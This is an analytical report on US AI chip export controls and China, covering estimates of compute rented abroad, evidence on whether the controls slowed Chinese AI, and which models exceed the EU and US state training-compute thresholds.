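Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This demand would have little point unless some providers got about half their revenue or more from Chinese customers. It doesn't indicate how large those providers are.

### Two attempts at a total

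ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e comes from a simulation that gave a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. As with smuggling, there is no good evidence for that multiplier. The analyst also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none gave a figure.

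*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is the sum of rentals that journalists have reported. The upper bound is the compute available for rent worldwide. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, which leaves 16 million. He then subtracts the compute set aside for American frontier labs, which leaves about 11 million, and lowers the total to 9 million after a closer look at the chips without a named owner.

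Chinese companies would reach the upper bound only by renting every available chip in the world, so it isn't a realistic estimate of their use. King thinks the true figure is likely near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. King's estimate is fairly close to ChinaTalk's, but both depend on press reports, and only ChinaTalk's includes an allowance for undiscovered deals.

King writes that rental could already be adding over 60% to China's compute, but the base for that percentage seems to leave out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts 1.82 million H100e inside China, including smuggled chips. Renting 670,000 H100e would add 37% to that total.

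According to a ChinaTalk article, Chinese developers probably can't use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. This objection seems weak. The heavy traffic during training is between chips at the same site, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on such rented chips. A more plausible obstacle, raised in a reader's comment on the article, is China's restrictions on sending user data abroad.

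### Estimating rental by subtraction

Another approach is to estimate how much compute Chinese AI needs, subtract what is in China and treat the rest as rented. This is a residual method, and it avoids having to find the deals. A second article in ChinaTalk provides the first number:

1. **Inference:** Serving all users, from chatbot customers to surveillance systems, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If chips in service are busy 55% of the time, this takes 431,000 H100e.
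2. **Training:** Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster is active for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so the work takes 128,000 H100e.
3. **The whole fleet:** These add up to about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all China's chips are operating at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

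Many of the inputs are guesses. For the training figure, the analyst started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and raised that number by half, because Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute. The estimate for business customers, the largest inference category, is 50,000 H100e, but it could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000. The 20% figure affects the total more than any of these. At 30% the total falls to 1.9 million, and at 10% it rises to 5.6 million.

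Subtracting the 1.82 million H100e inside China from 2.8 million leaves about 1 million, almost exactly ChinaTalk's other estimate of rental. But the errors in both totals carry over into a much smaller number. Combining the 90% intervals for legal, Chinese-made and smuggled chips gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e inside China, if their errors are independent. The rental implied by each combination, in millions of H100e, is:

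| Share of chips operating | Total need | If China has 1.4 | If China has 1.8 | If China has 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The number of rented chips can't be negative, so the bottom right-hand cell means only that its two inputs can't both be right. The extremes are unlikely to occur together, and treating the two totals' errors as independent narrows the residual to between about −0.3 and 3.8 million, which still includes zero. Even an exact count of the chips in China would narrow the range only slightly. If that count were 2.03 million, the total with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the residual would still be between −0.1 and 3.6 million.

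The third step has a more basic problem. The workloads require only 558,000 H100e, less than a third of what China already has at home, so the entire residual comes from the assumption about idle chips. ChinaTalk seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training clusters between runs. On average, about 271,000 H100e are working, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, which would leave no need to rent abroad. The 20% rate is also odd for rented compute, since few companies would pay for chips that sit in a warehouse.

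ChinaTalk's two analysts worked separately and compared results only at the end, so neither tuned their total to match the other's. But the 2.8 million total provides little confirmation, because the method behind it can also give 1.4 million or 5.6 million from the same workloads.

### The dispute over restricting rental

Supporters of restrictions see rental as a hole in the existing controls. They argue that it makes little sense to bar a Chinese company from buying a chip because of what it could train, then let it train the same model on the same chip in Johor. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Tan adds that rental weakens the US bargaining position, because permission to buy American chips is worth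 less to Beijing while Chinese companies can rent better ones.

Opponents argue that American suppliers would lose customers under restrictions. Vetting every renter raises a data centre's costs, and owners in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the vetting. This objection is weak in the short term because, as Tan notes, China has a severe shortage of chips to export, but it becomes stronger if Chinese production grows. Beijing could also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

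Restrictions could also end a source of intelligence. US law allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal something about its work. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries for this reason. If so, ending overseas rental would lose less intelligence than opponents fear. The November rule might increase the intelligence collected, because restricting only overseas rental gives Chinese developers a reason to move to data centres in the United States, where the government can see more of what they do. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want to stop them from renting there too.

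The likely effect of any restriction depends on how much compute Chinese developers rent abroad, and nobody has published that figure. Losing all of it would cut the compute available to them by more than a third if they rent 1.03 million H100e, but by about a tenth if they rent only the 235,000 in the known deals above. BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

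Answering this question would require cloud providers to report how many chips of each model they rent to customers whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and in which data centres. Many providers would first need to identify those customers. The licence applications due by February could give BIS part of this count for large overseas suppliers, but they would not cover rentals below the limit, recommender systems (which are exempt) or anything in data centres in the United States.

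## Have export controls slowed Chinese AI development?

Export controls have very probably left China with less AI compute than it would otherwise have, but nobody has measured how much weaker this has made Chinese models. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The controls could explain most of that lag or very little of it. Developers outside the US and China have also failed to reach the frontier, including those in allied countries that can buy American chips much more freely than China can.

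### What would count as success

Export controls could reduce the number of chips China gets, the compute it can use or the quality of its models, or slow its military's adoption of AI. They could also lengthen the American lead, which depends just as much on what American developers do. People who disagree about whether the controls "work" are often talking about different effects.

Barath Harithas makes a similar complaint in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Harithas argues that without "well-defined success metrics", analysts measure whatever is easy to count, and they praise the controls one month and condemn them the next. The paper projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. If the goal is a national lead in compute, that looks like success.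 Harithas thinks it matters more whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single developer to match the leading American developers. The largest American cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips, and Harithas judged that China could already build one like it. By that standard the controls had not yet worked, though they still might if a frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030.

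Both measures have weaknesses. The American lead is about three to one in number of chips but about seven to one in computing capacity. Harithas also counts 790,000 A800s and H800s in China, more than three times ChinaTalk's figure. As for concentration, a country can have 100,000 chips without running them as one cluster. Huawei's Horinger campus, one of China's largest, had only about 81,000 H100e in August 2026.

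*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, concludes that controls on chipmaking machines greatly slowed China's chip industry, but that controls on chips did not seriously slow its development of AI models. It also concludes that the lack of competitive hardware kept Chinese firms from building much AI infrastructure abroad.

The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that a delay of a few years would be very valuable if AI far beyond human ability were close and required the best chips. Otherwise, the United States would give up the world's largest chip market for little benefit. It based its case for looser controls on the view that AI progress had plateaued by February 2026. Progress has been fast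 since then, so that premise no longer holds, but the value of a delay still depends on how close such AI is.

### From a rule to a weaker model

US export controls can make a Chinese model worse only if they reduce the supply of chips to China, the smaller supply reduces the compute that developers can use, and having less compute affects the model. Any effects on military use or the American lead come after that. Public data is incomplete at every step.

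| Link | What outsiders can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to chips | Some licences; chipmakers' revenue | Deliveries to each buyer; what China would have bought without the rule |
| Chips to compute | Estimates of the national stock | How many chips are running, and for which developers, at home and abroad |
| Compute to models | A few disclosed training runs | Training compute for most models, including experiments |
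| Models to military use or a US lead | Test scores of released models | What the Chinese armed forces use; how good unreleased models are |

The link from export rules to chips is the best documented, because of an unusual disclosure in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

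But approved chips may never ship. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that deliveries of the H200, the main chip involved, were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the chips cost as much as H100s did in 2024, Nvidia sold at most 75,000 to 96,000 of them, or about a tenth of the number approved.

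This is hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two unnamed people as saying that 600,000 H200s are stockpiled in Hong Kong. At the same prices, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $19 billion, at least six times what Nvidia recorded. Nvidia may not have booked the sales yet, other companies may have sent the chips there, or one of the figures may be wrong.

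AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, which is surprising if chips are scarce there. One explanation is that state-owned firms bought chips for political reasons and ran their data centres badly. In that case a developer could be short of compute while chips sat idle in another province, and the national total would be a poor guide to what that developer could train.

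### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

The rules have changed direction several times since October 2022. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the Trump administration withdrew one major rule before its main requirements took effect and did not replace it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines, including some foreign products made with US technology |
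| October–November 2023 | Tighter rules cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion rule would extend chip licensing to many more countries |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds the AI Diffusion rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that the US will license H200 sales to China |
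| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales begins, with a 25% tariff and a cap tied to US sales |
| August 2026 | The first H200s ship |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops licensed shipments; a new rule covers data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |

Comparing Chinese AI before and after October 2022, when the US chip controls began, would not isolate their effect. Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800 to China for the next year, so the restrictions were fairly mild at first. Chinese companies could also see tighter rules coming and buy chips early. Early buying raises sales before a rule and lowers them after it, which exaggerates the rule's effect on sales. It also delays any effect on compute, because a chip bought in 2023 can still train a model in 2026.

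The timing of the controls also makes their effect harder to measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first broad controls, and demand for AI chips rose around the world. China's compute could have grown quickly after the controls and still have been far below what it would have been without them.

Since 2025, Beijing has added restrictions of its own, so if few H200s reach Chinese data centres in 2026, the cause may be a Chinese import decision rather than an American export rule. When the first H200s shipped in August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). By November it had reported the $2.4 billion and stopped shipping. The November rule on data centres abroad also requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new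 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so another comparison period has already begun.

### What the econometric studies measured

Several economists have studied US controls using better methods than a before-and-after comparison. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) study how four rounds of US rules between 2020 and 2023 affected trade. They use monthly exports from seven economies, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Taiwan, from January 2017 to August 2024. The data include 32 product codes covering chips, chipmaking machines and silicon wafers.

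Their method compares exports before and after the controls, to China and to other countries, and of targeted and untargeted products. Suppose exports of targeted products to China fall by 30% while exports of the same products to other countries fall by 5%. The controls could have caused the 25-point gap, but so could something else that hurt trade with China. To account for this, the method subtracts the same gap for untargeted semiconductor products. If that gap is 4 points, about 21 points remain that the controls could explain.

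That happens to be close to the actual result, a 21% fall in US chip exports to China. US exports of chipmaking machines did not change significantly. Other countries' exports of these machines to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, as Chinese buyers turned to suppliers in Japan, Singapore and especially the EU. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the controls reduced US chip exports about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have.

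The headline figure is less informative about AI than it sounds, because many of the chips Nvidia sells to China ship from Taiwan and never appear as US exports. Taiwan's exports of chips and machines to China fell after the US measures, which fits an effect on AI chips, but the product codes in customs data are too broad to confirm it. In the raw data, US and EU chip exports to China started to fall in the second half of 2021, a year before the main controls. The comparison with other products and countries should remove some of that trend, but after October 2022 the rules covered 11 of the 13 chip codes, which left few untargeted chips to compare with.

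Since 2013, the US has added more than 1,300 Chinese firms to the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines listed firms using 2012 to 2024 accounts from Orbis, a database of public and private companies. The US listed firms at different times, and the study compares each group's results after listing with those of firms not on the list. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on solvency.

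These large effects may overstate the damage to China's industry. A listed company can move its business to a new affiliate, and Albertson and colleagues say their data can't systematically show this. If half of a firm's lost revenue reappeared at a sister company, the study would still record the full loss. The list also includes firms unrelated to AI, such as some that helped build up disputed islands in the South China Sea.

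*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), follows US suppliers after Washington restricts sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as intended, but struggled to find new ones, and their combined market value fell by $130 billion. An earlier abstract of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, adds that the suppliers' profits and employment fell, and that they became more likely to drop Chinese customers the rules didn't target. According to Albertson and colleagues' summary of the findings, the Chinese customers offset their loss by finding new suppliers in China and other countries.

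Other researchers have mostly found that innovation increased under export controls. Albertson and colleagues cite a study which found that a 2007 US rule on military-related exports raised research spending at exposed Chinese firms by about 50%. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company that has to design around a part it can no longer buy will spend more on research and may file more patents even if its products get worse.

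None of these studies measures AI capability. They measure trade, company accounts, stock prices, research spending and patents, and a company can do badly on all of these and still produce a good AI model. Their methods would also be hard to apply to AI capability. The Entity List study can compare many firms on the list with many that are not, but only a handful of Chinese companies train models near the frontier, and the chip rules apply to the whole country at once.

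### The case for an effect

Demand for licences is good evidence that controls limited the supply of chips. If the 3.4 million chips in the applications were all as fast as the H200, they would equal 3.4 million H100e, compared with an estimated 1.8 to 2 million in China at the end of 2025. Some applications may overlap, and buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected refusals. Even much smaller demand would suggest that Chinese companies wanted more American chips than they had.

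Chinese executives say the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money. AI Frontiers also cites Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who suggested in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI. After releasing its R1 model that year, DeepSeek had to restrict access to the version it sold to developers, presumably because it couldn't serve everyone. Complaints are weak evidence, since almost any AI company would like more chips. DeepSeek's decision to restrict access is stronger evidence, but it concerns running a finished model, so it doesn't show that the model would have been better with more chips.

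The lag in capability comes closest to measuring what the controls were meant to affect. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and records how long Chinese models take to reach scores that American models have already reached. Since 2023, the delay has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Stanford University's *AI Index*, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), puts the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one. The two findings are compatible because a few months of progress can amount to a small difference in score, especially on tests that leading models have nearly mastered. The lag in months is more useful for judging a policy meant to delay Chinese AI development.

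The lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones still can't be attributed to the export controls, because the data begin in 2023, after the controls started, and there is no measurement from 2019 or 2021 for comparison. The United States also has far more private investment in AI than China, so its developers might have led anyway. The compute gap can't be attributed to the controls either, because American companies would have bought enormous numbers of chips in 2024 and 2025 regardless of the export rules.

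The lag is also smaller than the compute gap would suggest. OpenAI's estimated compute grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. A developer following the same path with one-seventh of the compute would be 16 or 17 months behind. One seven months behind would have a little under half the leader's compute. This comparison is rough because national totals are a poor guide to what individual developers have, but the discrepancy is large. Chinese companies might concentrate their chips better, rent enough compute abroad to make up part of the shortfall, train more efficiently or learn from American models.

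### The case against

The main argument that export controls have not slowed Chinese AI development is how good Chinese models are. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. An outside index ranked K3 third in the world. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. If the controls were hurting more each year, this lag would probably be growing by now, and there is little sign that it is.

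Stockpiling may explain part of this. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*), which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. By ChinaTalk's count, the H800s sold to China could have supplied V3's disclosed chip-hours in one day. The actual total was higher, since the disclosed figure leaves out earlier experiments, but one strong model clearly takes a very small share of the country's chips. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the early rules left enough chips in China to train a good model, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if new supplies stopped.

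Zhipu's GLM-5 is harder to explain this way. Brookings says it has coding abilities similar to those of Anthropic's tools and relies entirely on Chinese chips. If so, stocks of Nvidia chips contributed little to the model's abilities. Stocks of foreign parts might have contributed more, because many of Huawei's chips contain silicon made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea.

Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might collect a million answers from a leading American model and train its own to produce similar ones, which can take far less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Distillation would produce a short lag and good benchmark scores even if the controls had badly weakened China's ability to develop AI alone. It would also make Chinese progress depend on American progress, because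 the stronger model has to exist first. There is no public data on how much of any Chinese model's training data came from American models. American developers could estimate part of it by searching their own logs for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions.

Events in 2026 may offer a small test of whether Chinese developers relied heavily on the outputs of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a US order that required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched them off for everyone. Foreign access to the more widely used model returned on July 1. If Chinese developers relied heavily on the models' outputs, their work should have slowed during the gap. But the interruption affected only one company's models, and developers could have used answers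 collected earlier.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) emphasises efficiency instead. On this view, Chinese developers responded to scarce chips by learning to do more with fewer, and DeepSeek kept its costs down through better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by AI models). If American models generated some of that data, part of the efficiency gain came from distilling those models.

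Jin and colleagues have some evidence that the controls encouraged this shift. After October 2022, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on compressing models and running them cheaply. Around major US policy events, developers also made more copies, or forks, of open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The weekly increase was 0.143 forks per project for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American ones. This is an association, and other events in the same weeks, such as the release of a popular model, could also have raised the Chinese figure. Copying a project is also very different from training a competitive model.

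Even if scarcity did make Chinese developers more efficient, the effect on the American lead is unclear. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and an American company with seven times as many chips can use those methods too. Efficiency gains are therefore a bigger problem for a policy meant to deny China a capability altogether than for one meant to keep the United States ahead.

The remaining argument is that controls backfired by giving China's chip industry a protected market. Huawei's output is rising fast, and Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia need other suppliers. But Beijing was promoting domestic chips well before 2022, and Bonnet and colleagues think long-planned industrial policy probably explains much of the growth in production. The rules on chipmaking machines also make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet the demand that the chip rules create.

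According to AI Frontiers, without US pressure on the Netherlands, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool used for the most advanced chips, in 2019, and would then likely have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The sale was blocked, but the predicted outcome without that block depends on guesses about investment, skill and government support. Still, it is a reasonable answer to the claim that controls created China's chip industry, because the industry may have grown quickly since 2022 and still be much smaller than it would have been with the best machines.

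### What more data would settle

Several of these disputes are about facts that companies or governments already know or could collect. Delivery records would show how many licensed chips reached China. Counts of the chips each Chinese developer uses, in China and abroad, would replace the misleading national totals. If developers also disclosed how much compute they used to train each model and where the training data came from, researchers could see whether Chinese models reach a given score with less compute than American ones, and how much of any difference is due to distillation.

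All of this would describe China under the controls. Without them, Chinese companies would have bought more chips, but how many more depends on their budgets and on whether Beijing would still have pushed them to buy from Huawei. Nvidia's supply is also limited, so American customers would have received fewer chips, and American models might have been slightly worse.

Comparing Chinese developers with one another could narrow the range. The rules hit some harder than others, because a few had data centres abroad or had large stocks of Nvidia chips before the 2023 tightening. If controls slow AI development, the more exposed developers' models should have fallen behind the less exposed developers' models after each new rule. The comparison should start several years before the rules, to check that both groups had been improving at the same rate. It would also have to allow for the possibility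 that the companies with the most foresight about chips are better managed in other ways.

The H200 licences created another difference in exposure, but it is probably too small to show the controls' effect. Reuters reported that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of the chips. That many H200s have about 1% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The November rule on rented compute looks more promising, because refused licences would hurt developers that rely on rented chips much more than those with chips in China. Researchers would need to record how much each developer relies on rented chips before the February deadline, because companies will start to adjust as soon as they expect a refusal.

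Developers in other countries could be a second comparison group. If French or South Korean companies with good access to chips are as far behind the American frontier as Chinese companies are, the controls can't fully explain China's lag. But China has more AI researchers and larger technology companies than either country, so it might have been much closer to the frontier without controls.

Comparisons among Chinese developers also miss any effect that all of them share. If the controls raise chip prices across China, every developer gets less compute, and the difference between the most and least exposed developers shows only part of the harm. Open publication causes an error in the other direction. When DeepSeek publishes a way to save compute, its less exposed rivals benefit too, and the comparison misses a gain that the controls may have helped to cause.

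## Which models exceed the legal training-compute thresholds?

Developers had probably trained at least 33 AI models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold, by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. At least two of them probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models exceeded the EU threshold. Its list ends in mid-2025, before the duties attached to either threshold began, and most developers don't publish the figures needed to extend it.

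### The thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

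These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could impose fines starting a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list fall into that group, so most of the models that outsiders can name have the later deadline.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

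The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, as does Illinois's law. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Trump administration has set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models, but the scheme has no compute figure. The administration left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

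### Open models: parameters and tokens

Outsiders who calculate training compute from a model's size and data measure size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and data in tokens (short pieces of text).

For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations in total.

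Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the US threshold, so a modest error in either input wouldn't change which threshold the model exceeds.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the formula should include only these active parameters. A company that publishes its model for download reveals the parameter count, but outsiders still need the company to disclose the number of training tokens.

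### Closed models: chips and time

Outsiders may know roughly how many chips a developer used to train a closed model, and for how long. They estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips reached. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI.

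Suppose the press reports that a developer trained a model on 30,000 H100s over "about three months". An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP per second. The table shows the training compute, in units of 10^26 FLOP, for several reasonable readings of that report.

| Training time | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
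| 90 days | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| 120 days | 0.92 | 1.23 | 1.54 |

Even if the run lasted exactly 90 days, the model could be on either side of the 10^26 threshold. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, every figure would double, and only the top-left one would stay below the threshold. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer can cross a threshold partly by choosing a less precise format.

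The method gives a clearer answer when a developer discloses more. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At 30% to 50% of the 16-bit peak, that is 3 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at 50% of the 8-bit peak, it would be just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's chip-hour figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the EU doesn't count most of them.

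When outsiders know neither the data nor the chips used to train a model, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute from test scores. It plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve for each test, and reads off the compute that normally corresponds to the model's score. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for some models and estimated them from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

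Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation also raises their scores. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method has become much less useful.

Epoch AI's database gives each estimate one of three confidence levels. "Confident" means the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate with 90% probability, "likely" means within a factor of 10, and "speculative" means within a factor of about 31. The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are only a factor of 10 apart, so any "likely" estimate between them has an interval that includes both.

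### How much developers have published

Nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have what it calls high-precision estimates. They include Llama 3.1 405B, two of xAI's Grok models and several Chinese models. Epoch AI describes only one figure, Inflection-2's, as a total that the developer reported directly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of those has a high-precision estimate.

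Eight entries on Epoch AI's list have no training-compute figure. Epoch AI includes these models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they perform well and their developers had enough chips. This is reasonable, but it means the list partly reflects a judgement about which companies could have crossed the threshold.

Some models are on the list by a small margin. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. A better model doesn't necessarily take more compute, so the lower figure may well have been right.

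Epoch AI's figures for Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) both exceed the higher threshold of 10^26. The Opus 4 figure is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also cite Epoch AI for a count of two models above 10^26. They wrote in April 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4, so Opus 4 can't be one of their two.

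Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. That distance is wrong, because Llama 3.1 405B, a well-documented model from 2024, was less than a factor of three below the threshold. The claim that no model had crossed it is also very hard to reconcile with the estimate for Grok-3.

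Epoch AI's list gives neither a published training-compute total nor an estimate for the leading models of 2026. This suggests that no developer has published a total for these models, though the list may have missed a recent disclosure. Epoch AI's wider database includes models with unknown compute, but its chart tool leaves them out, according to *Data on AI Models*. A chart of training compute over time can therefore show models from developers that disclose their inputs and omit larger models from developers that don't.

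The American state laws won't show which models exceed the thresholds. California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model that gives its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but the report doesn't have to include training compute. New York will also require large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider, among other factors, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

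### What counts as training

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which computation to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for this and that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

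*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, unless a specific exception applies. The Commission's guidelines generally count more, including all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

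| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | State laws | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Included | Included | Included |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Training a larger model for distillation | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |
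| Training reward models | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |

**Reinforcement learning** is a training stage in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Everyone agrees that this compute counts toward the thresholds, but outsiders can rarely measure it. The formula above requires the number of tokens, which depends on how many attempts the model made, and developers seldom publish that figure.

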